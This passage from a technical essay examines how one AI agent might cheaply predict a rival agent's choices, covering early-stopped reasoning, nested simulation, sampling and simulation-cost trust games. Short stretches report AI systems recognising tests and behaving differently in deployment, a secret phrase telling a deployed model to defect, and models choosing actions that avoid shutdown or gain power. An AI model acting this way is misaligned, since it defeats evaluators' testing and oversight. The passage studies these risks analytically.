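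A predictor that waits for repeated signals before stopping saves less computation but is more reliable. On a set of competition maths problems, Scalena and colleagues kept 89 percent of the full accuracy and saved 39 percent of the tokens when they stopped at the probe's first signal. When they waited for five signals in a row, they kept 98 percent of the accuracy and saved 26 percent of the tokens. Stopping every run at a fixed point did worse, because the boundary comes at a different place in each run.

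Suppose B writes 20,000 tokens in 200 seconds and settles on its action halfway through, and A must run another 5 percent of B's reasoning to confirm the choice. Using its copy of B, A then has its prediction after 110 seconds, 90 seconds before B acts, and has used 0.55 units of its one-unit budget.

The checks can be short. To measure when an agent settles on an action, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) forces it to choose at up to 80 points in its reasoning. If A checked B at 80 points and each check took five tokens, the checks would add 400 tokens, or 2 percent of B's 20,000. This assumes that A's software saves its work on the earlier text instead of reprocessing it at every check. A can't plan on a fixed number of tokens, because reasoning length varies greatly between decisions. In that experiment, the median was 1,480 tokens and the longest was 9,733.

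#### Late changes and answers that are too good

An early answer can be wrong even when the model is confident. In an example from Boppana and colleagues, R1 had to predict what a line of code written in Python 2 syntax would print in Python 3. A probe put about 90 percent on the answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38, R1 identified the version difference and switched to "None of the above". A predictor that stopped at 80 percent confidence would have missed the change. Because the probe was well calibrated, about one in ten of its 90 percent predictions should be wrong.

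*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten stopping methods on five models and found none that worked best everywhere. With full reasoning, gpt-oss-20b got 82.4 percent of maths and science questions right. One method kept that accuracy but hardly stopped the model early. Two others lowered accuracy to 77.3 percent, and the worst lowered it to 45.0 percent. For most methods, the main cause of failure was stopping before the model had a reliable answer. On programming and factual questions, the methods generally offered a poorer trade-off between accuracy and tokens, and some gave less accurate answers than the same model with no reasoning.

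In the same comparison, answers also sometimes got worse with more reasoning. When an early answer was correct, later attempts on the same run were wrong in 0.8 to 20.6 percent of cases, depending on the model and the task. Nguyen and colleagues then sampled eight answers at each of many random stopping points and found more reversals than chance variation could explain.

These reversals matter more to A than the accuracy scores suggest, because most of the tests count an early answer as a success if it is correct, whereas A needs to predict B's final answer. If B reaches a correct conclusion and then abandons it, A will mispredict B by stopping early. A should therefore test its stopping rule against B's final answers, as Datta and colleagues did when they trained their probes to predict each model's final answer.

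If B has a time limit, its actual choice can also differ from the answer A forces from a partial run. According to *Settle* (2026), about 84 to 88 percent of runs on the competition maths problems reached a correct answer early and kept it, typically after 19 to 32 percent of the reasoning. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one model scored 85.6 percent when it reasoned as usual, but would have scored 94.4 percent with the best stopping point chosen in hindsight. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the gap shrank to 1.4 points, so many of the runs limited to 8,000 tokens had probably run out before giving an answer. Similarly, a forced answer could mislead A by showing that B favours cooperation when the real B will run out of time and defect by default.

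Some models also keep reasoning after the marker that should end it. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, did so in nearly half of the earliest stops that Nguyen and colleagues tested, while gpt-oss-20b almost never did. Reading the probabilities of "cooperate" and "defect" avoids the extra text, but the answer may not be meaningful if the model is stopped mid-argument.

None of these experiments asked a model to choose between cooperating and defecting. If A can run B in full on practice negotiations, it can measure how often B's decision changes late in its computation. B could deliberately avoid early prediction by leaving its decision to the last step, and even a well-meaning B may decide that late if its last step is to predict A.

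### Cutting off nested simulation

When two programs simulate each other, Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) ends the chain with a random choice. His program works as follows:

1. With a small probability *g*, called the grounding probability, cooperate without simulating the rival.
2. Otherwise, simulate the rival playing against this program, and take the same action as the simulated rival.

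Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Here the rounds are levels of simulation. When both players submit this program, the innermost copy cooperates outright, the copy above it cooperates in response, and so on up to the real players. Both players therefore always cooperate, however many levels are simulated.

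Each program in the chain ends it with probability *g*. The chance that the chain contains exactly *k* program runs, including the real player's own, is

(1 − *g*)ᵏ⁻¹ × *g*.

The average number of runs is 1/*g*, and the chance of needing more than *m* runs is (1 − *g*)ᵐ. If *g* = 1/2 and A can complete at most five runs, the chance of needing more is (1/2)⁵, or about 3 percent.

| *g* | Average runs | Chance of needing more than 5 | Runs needed to finish 99% of the time |
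|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3% | 7 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 33% | 21 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 59% | 44 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 95% | 459 |

A high *g* therefore saves compute, but *g* can't be too high, because a rival that always defects gets 4 whenever the program cooperates outright. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists potentially long run times among the program's weaknesses. Long run times matter wherever there is a deadline. Filan describes a tournament in which programs could read each other's code and were disqualified if they ran for too long.

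A chain with a fixed number of levels would take a predictable amount of compute, but a program that detected it was at the top would have a reason to defect, because no other program would be simulating it and its choice couldn't affect any prediction. If the chain ends at random, a program can't determine whether it is the real player or a copy inside another program's simulation. Cooper and colleagues compare this to a repeated game in which the players never know which round is the last.

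#### More than two players

With three players, the simple version can fail to finish. If each program simulates both of the others, the first level contains 2(1 − *g*) simulations on average, the second contains 4(1 − *g*)², and so on. Cooper and colleagues show that for any *g* below 1/2, the chance of finishing is at most *g*/(1 − *g*), which is 11 percent when *g* = 0.1.

All the programs receive the same sequence of random numbers, which is used to keep them from simulating one another forever. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below *g*, and the count sets the maximum depth of its simulations. Before it simulates the other programs, it removes at least one number from the front of the sequence they receive, so every simulated program starts with a smaller count and the process must end.

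The simulation can still take a very long time, because different branches repeat the same simulations. When two or more of the programs have a *g* below 1/2, the expected run time is infinite, even though the programs are certain to finish. Storing and reusing each result makes the expected time finite, since each level then needs only one simulation per player. The expected time then grows as a polynomial in 1/*g*.

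#### Which outcomes these programs can sustain

Cooper and colleagues prove that their programs, when given shared random numbers, can sustain any possible set of average payoffs that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on that player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, that lowest payoff is 1, the payoff for mutual defection.

Without shared random numbers, the result still holds if each player's payoff is the sum of a separate contribution from each player's action. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here has this property, because defecting adds 1 to a player's own payoff and cooperating adds 3 to the other player's. With suitable programs of this kind, A and B could therefore sustain mutual cooperation. They could also sustain an unequal outcome in which A always cooperates and B cooperates 60 percent of the time, since their expected payoffs,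 1.8 for A and 3.4 for B, are both above the 1 that each can guarantee by defecting.

Other games are harder. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, three pirates can split 30 gold pieces equally, but a pirate who defects can run off with 14. The other two can stop a defector only if both hire a lawyer. Without shared random numbers, they run their simulations independently, so sometimes only one of them sees a defection and hires a lawyer. A pirate who defects three quarters of the time then averages more than 10 pieces. Cooper and colleagues prove that no set of programs that rely only on simulation can sustain the equal split under these conditions.

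They also describe a game in which one simulation is too few. Player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then be fair and return $4, or be greedy and keep everything. Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money only if the simulated player is fair. If player 2 is greedy a quarter of the time, it receives the money in 75 percent of games and keeps an average of $3 in those games. Its overall average is $2.25, more than the $2 it would get by always being fair.

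If player 1 instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only when both are fair, the same player 2 receives it in 56 percent of games and averages $1.69. No rate of greed earns player 2 more than $2, so its best choice is always to be fair. The simulations can't start an endless chain, because player 2's program in this equilibrium is always fair and never simulates anyone.

### Choosing where to cut

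The three kinds of cut differ in what they save and in how they fail.

| Cut | What A saves | How the prediction can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Search one level less | About two thirds of the work, if each level triples it | The last level changes B's choice |
| Stop the reasoning once the answer is steady | Often a quarter to two thirds of the tokens | A stops too soon, or B changes its mind late |
| End nested simulation at random | An endless chain becomes 1/*g* runs on average | A cooperates outright with a defector, or the chain runs past the deadline |

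The first two cuts shorten each run of B, which saves both time and compute. They fail mostly on close decisions, which A can often recognise because the top options have similar scores or the forced answer keeps changing. A can then let the run continue or, if there is no time, defect. With the random ending, A gets no such warning, because a program that cooperates outright has not examined its rival. The random ending also limits the number of runs without shortening them.

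A may therefore need both kinds of cut. Suppose A keeps half of its one-unit budget for its own decision, and each agent first cooperates outright with probability *g* = 1/2. An agent that doesn't cooperate outright has to reason about the plan before it decides, and a full run of that reasoning takes one unit. A has only half a unit left for simulation, so it fails whenever neither A nor its first copy of B cooperates outright, which happens 25 percent of the time. If A can stop each run after a quarter of the reasoning, as Gemma 4's early commitment would often allow, half a unit is enough for two runs, and A fails to finish only about 6 percent of the time. But each early stop adds a chance of error, and a mistake anywhere in the chain can affect A's decision.

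## Estimating a rival's policy from samples

Stopping a run early can mislead A about how it would have ended, and even a complete run can mislead A if B's choice is partly random. By running B many times on the same input, A can estimate how often B cooperates, but it can't be sure what B will do in the real negotiation. If B cooperates in 90 percent of runs, A's best prediction is cooperation, which will be wrong 10 percent of the time however many samples A takes.

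*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of simulation. In pure-strategy simulation, the predictor learns which action the rival will take, including the result of any random choice. In mixed-strategy simulation, it learns only the probability of each action. Against a program that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, a predictor using pure-strategy simulation wins every round, while mixed-strategy simulation gives it no advantage. If the program's designer instead picks a move at random and submits a program that always plays it, both kinds of simulation reveal the move, because the random choice comes before the simulation.

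Pure-strategy simulation of a language model requires the random seed and the other conditions for an exact replay. Without the seed, A can learn only B's probabilities, which it can estimate by sampling.

### How many samples A needs

Let q be the probability that B cooperates, and let q̂ be the share of n independent runs in which it does. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the estimate is off by ε or more:

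P(|q̂ − q| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

For an estimate within 5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05 when ε = 0.05. This requires n ≥ ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²), or at least 738 samples. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many.

| Margin of error | Samples needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 185 |
| 5 points | 738 |
| 1 point | 18,445 |

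If every sample is a full run of B, 738 samples take 738 units of compute, but A has only one. At the price in the earlier replay example, the samples cost $738. Running them one after another takes 41 hours, or 200 seconds if A has enough machines to run them all at once.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for every value of q, so it often gives a larger sample size than necessary. If B cooperates about 95 percent of the time, the normal approximation gives about 73 samples for the same 5-point margin. A needs even fewer when it only has to tell two very different policies apart. If B cooperates either 90 percent or 10 percent of the time, A can identify the right policy more than 99 percent of the time by taking the majority result of five runs.

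Rare defections are harder to rule out. A rival that defects 1 percent of the time has probability 0.99ⁿ of never defecting in n runs, which falls below 5 percent at n = 299. To rule out a defection rate of 1 percent or more at 95 percent confidence, A therefore needs 299 runs without a defection. For a rate of 0.1 percent, it needs 2,995.

Language models commonly have rare behaviours of this kind. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests that the models should refuse. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests at temperature zero, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them when randomly sampled 10,000 times per request.

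A can give B a reason to cooperate without knowing q, the probability that B cooperates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A can run a copy of B once and make the same move as the copy. A's cooperation adds 3 to B's payoff and B's own defection adds 1, so B averages 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q. B therefore does best by always cooperating, provided that it knows A's rule and that the copy has the same policy as B. But one full run uses up A's whole budget, and one sample is not enough in games where B gains more by defecting.

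### A rival that knows A can see only its odds

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues study such a game. A can lend B $100,000, which B can use to make a $40,000 profit. If B cooperates, they split the profit and each gains $20,000. If B defects, it keeps A's money, so A loses $100,000 and B gains $100,000. If A declines to lend, both get nothing. Before deciding, A can pay $2,000 to learn B's exact policy, but not the result of B's random choice.

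If B cooperates with probability q, A earns an average of 20q − 100(1 − q) = 120q − 100 by trusting B. This is positive when q is above 5/6, or about 83.3 percent. B earns an average of 100 − 80q when A trusts it, so B earns more by cooperating less.

| B's cooperation rate | A's average from trusting | A's average after paying 2 | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| 99% | 18.8 | 16.8 | 20.8 |
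| 85% | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| 83.4% | 0.1 | −1.9 | 33.3 |

A will still trust B if B has a 1 percent chance of defecting, so B's designer can lower the cooperation rate from 100 to 99 percent. By the same reasoning, the designer can lower it to 85 percent, where A's expected gain only just makes up for the resources it used on the simulation. But A has already used those resources by the time it sees the policy, and it will trust B at any rate above 5/6 (about 83 percent), so the designer lowers the rate to just above that.

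At that rate, A loses almost the full 2 whenever it simulates, so it has no reason to simulate and must either trust B blindly or walk out. If A trusts blindly, B does best by always defecting, so A walks out and both get 0. By contrast, Kovařík and colleagues showed in their 2023 paper that both players can gain in this game with pure-strategy simulation.

#### A partial-trust option

Cooperation becomes possible again if A has a safer way to deal with B. In an extended version of the game, A can secretly register the business in a country with higher taxes but more secure banks. This lowers the profit but limits what B can steal.

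| A's choice | If B cooperates, each gets | If B defects, A gets | If B defects, B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trust | 20 | −100 | 100 |
| Partial trust | 10 | −25 | 25 |
| Walk out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Partial trust earns A an average of 35q − 25. Full trust is better when 120q − 100 exceeds 35q − 25, so q must be above 75/85, or about 88 percent. Below that rate, A switches to partial trust and B's average drops from 29.4 to 11.8. B's designer therefore stops at 88 percent, where A still earns 5.9 before the cost of simulation.

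A can't simulate every time in equilibrium, because it would then gain by skipping the simulation. In the equilibrium that Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues describe, the designer usually submits the 88 percent program but sometimes submits one that always defects. A sometimes simulates and otherwise chooses partial trust without simulating. The payoffs determine how often each happens. Simulating lowers A's payoff by 2 but prevents a loss of 25 whenever it catches a defector, so A is indifferent between simulating and not when 2/25, or 8 percent, of the programs are defectors. The designer is indifferent between the two programs when A simulates about 31 percent of the time. A then averages about 3.4 and B about 17.2, whereas both get 0 in the game without simulation.

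The paper proves that a similar equilibrium exists in a broad class of games with graded levels of trust, as long as the simulation cost is low enough and two other conditions hold. First, some partial option must offer A more gain per unit of possible loss than full trust does. Here the ratios are 10/25 for partial trust and 20/100 for full trust. Second, B's payoff from cooperating under full trust must be high enough that B does not prefer to settle for partial trust.

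B must not be able to see which level of trust A has chosen. If it could, its program could defect whenever A chose partial trust, making that option worthless, and cooperate just over 5/6 of the time under full trust. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove more generally that if the rival observes the simulator's move before acting, mixed-strategy simulation can't create any equilibrium that is better for both players than those the game already had. The rival can respond harshly to every move except one, and leave the simulator no more from that move than it could guarantee itself anyway. The theorem assumes that the rival never picks a response when another would be better for both players.

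#### Other games, and why there is no simple rule

Mixed-strategy simulation also helps when two players have to agree on a project before they can trust each other. In one example with two possible projects, a player would rather stay out if it expects the other to exploit the deal or pick a different project. Without simulation, both stay out. With it, B's designer usually submits a program for the project A prefers but sometimes for the other project, and A simulates often enough to make this worthwhile for both.

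Learning less about a rival can be an advantage. In another example, B cooperates and then has to keep its profit in a password-protected account. If A can predict B's random choices, it can predict the password and take the money, so B refuses to deal with A. Cooperation remains possible if A can see only B's probabilities, because a random password is then safe.

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues also prove that it is NP-hard to determine whether mixed-strategy simulation would add an equilibrium that is better for both players than every existing one. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can answer this question for all games in time that grows polynomially with the size of the game. The difficulty arises in games with many actions, and small games like those above can be solved by hand. Still, there is unlikely to be a simple general rule for when simulation helps. Even where it helps, the original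 equilibria remain, so A and B could still end up in the one where A walks out.

#### What changes when A has only samples

Cooperation breaks down in the simple trust game partly because A reads B's policy exactly. If A instead has to estimate the policy from samples, B has a reason to leave a margin. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies a leader that commits to a random policy and a follower that sees only N samples of it. In one example, a leader whose policy sits exactly on the follower's threshold earns 1/2 if the follower knows the policy, but averages 0 if the follower has to estimate it. More samples do not remove the loss, because an estimate of a rate on the threshold falls on the wrong side about half the time. The leader does better by moving its policy slightly inside the threshold.

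In the trust game, suppose A takes 100 samples and trusts B if at least 84 of them are cooperative. If B cooperates exactly 5/6 of the time, A trusts it about half the time and B earns about 16 on average. If B cooperates 90 percent of the time, A trusts it 98 percent of the time, B earns about 27 on average, and A earns nearly 8 before paying for the samples. Muthukumar and Sahai assume that the follower, here A, gets its samples for free, so their result does not show whether A would pay for them. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues leave simulation by repeated random samples to future work.

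The unravelling also depends on A trusting B whenever doing so raises A's average payoff. If A's program is public and A can't change it, A can be stricter, like the player in Cooper and colleagues' example who ran two simulations. A could run B four times and trust it only if B cooperates in all four runs. B's average payoff is then q⁴(100 − 80q), which is highest when B always cooperates (q = 1).

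| B's cooperation rate | Chance that A trusts B | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 20 |
| 95% | 81% | 19.5 |
| 90% | 66% | 18.4 |
| 83.3% | 48% | 16.1 |

With only one sample, B would do best by cooperating 62.5 percent of the time, and A would lose an average of 25 every time it trusted B. Each sample reduces A's payoff by 2, so four samples take up 8 of the 20 it earns. If A could secretly skip them, it would have an incentive to do so, and B would again have a reason to defect.

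### Finding rare defections with fewer runs

Plain sampling wastes most of its runs when defection is rare. As *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out, n samples nearly always give an estimate of zero for any probability far below 1/n, so they can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

If A has B's weights, it can use importance sampling: it samples from an altered copy of B that defects more often, then corrects for the alteration. For each run that ends in defection, A divides the probability that B would write that text by the probability that the altered copy would. A text with a probability of one in a million under B and one in 10,000 under the altered copy counts as one hundredth of a defection. The average of these ratios over all runs, counting cooperative runs as zero, is an unbiased estimate of B's defection rate.

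Angell and colleagues made harmful answers more likely by adding a vector to their models' activations. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. An altered copy has to resemble B closely, or a few runs with huge weights will dominate the estimate.

With plain sampling, reliably estimating the probability of a one-in-100,000 event could take about a million runs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to direct more of the sampling toward the rare event without changing the model. The method starts many runs at once, each with an equal share of the total weight. At several points during generation, it uses the model's activations to group the unfinished texts by how likely they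 seem to lead to the event. It then copies texts in promising groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps the same total. Poor grouping makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

#### Forecasting from many practice negotiations

Both methods estimate B's defection rate on one input. A may also want to know whether B is likely to defect in any of thousands of future negotiations, when it can test only a few hundred. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to extrapolate from a small set of inputs to a much larger one. Applied to A's problem, it works as follows:

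1. For each practice negotiation, estimate the probability p that B defects.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of negotiations that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to negotiations too rare to appear in the practice set.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For example, suppose the riskiest 1 percent of negotiations each have a defection probability of at least 0.1 percent, and the riskiest 0.1 percent each have at least 1 percent. On a line through these two points, the minimum would be about 5 percent for the riskiest one in 10,000 and about 13 percent for the riskiest one in 100,000. A could thus predict likely defections before seeing any.

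Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also tested it on questions that are closer to a choice between cooperating and defecting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to choose between two actions, and the bad one gained power, avoided shutdown or copied the model elsewhere. The researchers varied the instructions that set the model's role. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler statistical model. The average error was 14 points when no instructions in the practice set had made the bad choice more likely than not.

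Most of these tests were inexpensive because the researchers could read the probability of a short answer directly from the model. If B reasons at length before answering, A has to estimate that probability by sampling. At $1 per run, 100 runs on each of 1,000 practice negotiations cost $100,000. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten inputs happen to score highest, and they assume that the practice negotiations come from the same distribution as the real ones.

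### Computing an average from the weights

In principle, A could also estimate B's average behaviour without running it on any samples. Suppose a neuron's input is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron replaces negative inputs with 0. Its average output can be calculated directly as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Estimating that average by sampling, with a typical error of 0.01, would take about 3,400 draws.

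In May 2026, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, extended this idea to whole networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a function such as the one above to each neuron. The task is to estimate a network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

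The method describes the numbers in each layer by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher orders describe how far the distribution departs from a normal one. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the input and works out those of each layer from the layer before. It handles matrix multiplications exactly, but approximates the functions applied to each neuron with polynomials and drops the terms that matter least. Raising K, the highest order tracked, gives a more accurate answer but takes more computation.

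For a network with n neurons per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues proved that the best version of their algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², a factor of n less. The proof covers networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and polynomial functions, and requires the target error to be small enough relative to the width. It omits constant factors, which grow with depth, so the actual speedup at a given width can be more or less than n-fold.

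In experiments at width 256, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling for networks with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), and about 10 to 100 times more efficient, sometimes more, for networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the method fell behind sampling when K reached 4. These figures count only arithmetic operations, and the current software also spends a lot of time on other steps, so the saving in running time is smaller.

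The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much compute as drawing 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of roughly one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30 percent. Plain sampling with the same compute would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

A can't yet use this to predict B. Training gives a network's weights a structure that random weights lack, and Wu and colleagues describe trained networks as an open problem. B also has many more than eight layers and makes a new random choice at every token, whereas the networks in these tests run once and make no random choices. The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, and none exists for negotiations.

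Wu and colleagues nevertheless conjecture that analyzing a network's workings can match any sampling method, given a record of how training produced its weights. If they are right, an analyst could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play. To use this approach, A would need B's training history as well as B's weights.

Other researchers have made some progress with trained models by combining sampling with analysis of activations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tested such methods on language models with one, two and four layers, estimating how often a particular token would be the model's top choice across random inputs. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. The paper's own method breaks a rare event into a series of likelier steps. For example, a one-in-a-million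 chance becomes six steps with a one-in-ten chance each. This method was usually less biased than an earlier one, which tended to overestimate the probability of the rarest events. Overestimating B's defection rate would protect A from exploitation but could also make A refuse a rival that would have cooperated.

### When the sampled rival acts differently in the real encounter

All of these estimates assume that B has the same policy in A's tests as in the real negotiation. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why this matters. A company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its AI is misaligned, and assumes that a misaligned AI would defect on 1 percent of tasks. If the AI passes 1,000 tests without defecting, the odds that it is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned AI can recognise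 the tests and behaves well in all of them, passing leaves the chance at 50 percent.

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode during them. Language models can sometimes recognise tests too. In one evaluation, Claude 3.7 considered giving wrong answers on purpose, noted in its reasoning that the situation looked like a test, and answered correctly.

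Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues model testing as a game in which the evaluator tests one copy of an AI and deploys another only if the first complies. If the AI can't tell the two situations apart, it must defect at the same rate d in both. It gets away with defecting only if it complies in the test and then defects in deployment, which has probability d(1 − d), or at most 25 percent. With 299 tests, the maximum is about 0.12 percent. An AI that can tell the situations apart can comply in every test and then defect with certainty.

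A copy of B that receives exactly the same input as B has the same policy, even if it suspects a test, so the samples can mislead A in this way only if the inputs differ. Angell and colleagues found that even ordinary rewording of a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If A samples B in advance, it has to guess the wording of the real negotiation. If it waits for the real input, it has to run all its samples at once and finish before the deadline. Even then, B's company could add a secret phrase to the real B's instructions telling it to defect, and A's copies of B would never receive that phrase.

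## How much a prediction may cost before cooperation fails

Suppose that every copy of B behaves exactly as the real B will, so A's predictions are always right. Each prediction still has a simulation cost, c, in money, compute or time. A won't simulate B if c is more than the deal is worth, but cooperation can fail even when c is lower. A may skip the simulation and simply trust B, and B may then exploit A.

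### A trust game with a simulation cost

Kovařík and colleagues worked out this case in their 2023 paper, using a trust game like the one in the last section but with different payoffs. A has $100,000 in savings and can let B invest it. If B cooperates, the investment makes a profit of $50,000, which they split equally. If B defects, it keeps all $150,000. If A walks out, neither gains anything. A can pay c to learn what B will do before deciding whether to let B invest. The payoffs below are in thousands of dollars, with A's first.

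| A's choice | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| Trust without simulating | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Simulate, then trust only if B will cooperate | 25 − c, 25 | −c, 0 |

Without simulation, B would defect if A trusted it, so A walks out. Now suppose A can simulate B, but doing so lowers A's payoff by c = 7. If A always simulated, B would always cooperate. But A could then raise its payoff by 7 by trusting B without simulating, and B would then gain by defecting. In the cooperative equilibrium, both agents therefore randomise, each with probabilities that make the other indifferent between its options.

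Let x be the probability that B defects. A's average payoff is

25(1 − x) − 100x if it trusts B without simulating, and

25(1 − x) − c if it simulates.

These are equal when 100x = c, so B defects 7 percent of the time when c = 7. Let s be the probability that A simulates B; otherwise, A trusts B. If B cooperates, it gets 25 whether or not A simulates. If B defects, it gets 150 when A doesn't simulate and 0 when A does, an average of 150(1 − s). B's average payoffs from cooperating and defecting are equal when s = 5/6.

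In this equilibrium, A averages 16.25 and B averages 25. A would get 25 from a rival that always cooperated, so its average is 8.75 lower. Of that difference, 5.83 is the cost of simulating B five times out of six, 1.75 is the profit A misses because B sometimes defects, and 1.17 is the money A loses when it trusts B without simulating and B defects.

A would do better if it could commit to simulating every time, in a program that B could read. B would then always cooperate, and A would get 25 − 7 = 18. Kovařík and colleagues assume that A can't make this commitment.

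As in the last section, there is also an equilibrium in which A walks out. At c = 7, if B defects at least 72 percent of the time, neither trusting nor simulating is worthwhile for A. When A walks out, B gets 0 whatever it does, so it has no reason to change.

The analysis assumes that B can't tell whether A has simulated it. It also assumes that A learns B's exact action, because a rival that randomises unpredictably can undo the equilibrium (see the previous section).

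### The highest cost A can pay

For other values of c, the same calculation gives a defection rate of c/100 and an average payoff for A of 25 − 1.25c. This payoff reaches zero at c = 20, which is 80 percent of the 25 that A gains from a successful deal. Above that, A does better by walking out, and the cooperative equilibrium disappears.

A simulation is worth at most 20 to A, however B behaves. It reaches that value when B defects 20 percent of the time. A would then average 0 without knowing B's action, whether it trusted B or walked out. Knowing B's action would let A earn 25 in the 80 percent of cases where B cooperates, an average of 20. The simulation is worth less if B defects less often, because A would already profit on average from trusting B without it, and also if B defects more often, because A would have fewer chances to profit.

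Let G be A's gain when B cooperates and L its loss when B defects. The highest workable cost is then

G × L/(G + L).

If A stands to lose as much as it could gain, simulating B can use up at most half of that gain before cooperation fails. If A stands to lose nine times as much, the limit rises to 90 percent. A larger possible loss gives A more reason to simulate B, so B can't defect as often without prompting A to simulate every time.

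One might expect A to simulate more often as simulation gets cheaper, but it doesn't.

| Simulation cost | B defects | A simulates | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 83% | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 83% | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 83% | 6.25 | 25 |
| Above 20 | No cooperative equilibrium | 0% | 0 | 0 |

A's simulation rate has to leave B indifferent between cooperating and defecting. The cost of simulation doesn't affect B's payoffs, so A's rate is the same at any cost. B's defection rate has to leave A indifferent between simulating and trusting. A is indifferent only when the information from simulating is worth exactly what it costs, so B's defection rate changes with the cost. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally, except at a finite number of costs where the equilibrium can change abruptly.

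B therefore gains nothing if the cost falls from 15 to 1, but gains 25 if it falls from 21 to 19. Kovařík and colleagues (2024) note that a player in B's position may have some influence over this cost. If B wants A's trust, it can make its program easier to analyse or even cover part of the cost, and if the two are adversaries, it can obscure the program.

### Games in which simulation does harm

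The trust game suits simulation because lack of trust is the only obstacle to a deal. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of such games, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players if it reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. These are games in which both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if B could openly commit to one action. The proof also assumes that B's payoff never depends on how A chooses between equally good replies.

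In other games, simulation may help only one player. In a zero-sum game, A's ability to simulate B can never benefit B. For example, suppose A and B each pick a whole number from 1 to N. B pays A one dollar if the numbers match, and A pays B one dollar if they don't. A wants simulation to cost as little as possible, while B wants it to cost too much for A to use.

The ability to simulate can hurt A even when simulating uses no resources and A can choose not to do it. Kovařík and colleagues give this example, again with A's payoff first.

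| | B goes left | B goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A goes down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is better for B whatever A does, so without simulation B goes left, A goes down, and A gets 2. If B expects A to simulate it, B knows that A will respond to its actual choice. B then goes right, because A will respond by going up, which gives B 2, while going left would lead A to go down and give B only 1. A now gets 1, and can't do better by refusing to simulate, because up is still its best reply to right. The old equilibrium remains possible if simulation is free, but disappears if someone pays A to simulate.

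Simulation can also hurt both players. In the password game from the last section, each loses the 100 it would have earned from a joint business.

In some games, both players can profit only if simulating B reduces A's payoff, but not by a prohibitive amount. This happens when a deal is unfair to A if A never simulates and unfair to B if A always does, and either player can opt out.

Determining whether simulation helps is computationally hard in general, as it is with mixed-strategy simulation. Kovařík and colleagues show that the problem is much easier when simulating subtracts little from the simulator's payoff and the payoff table contains no exact ties or other coincidences. An algorithm can then find every equilibrium in time proportional to the number of cells in the table.

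### When both agents pay to check

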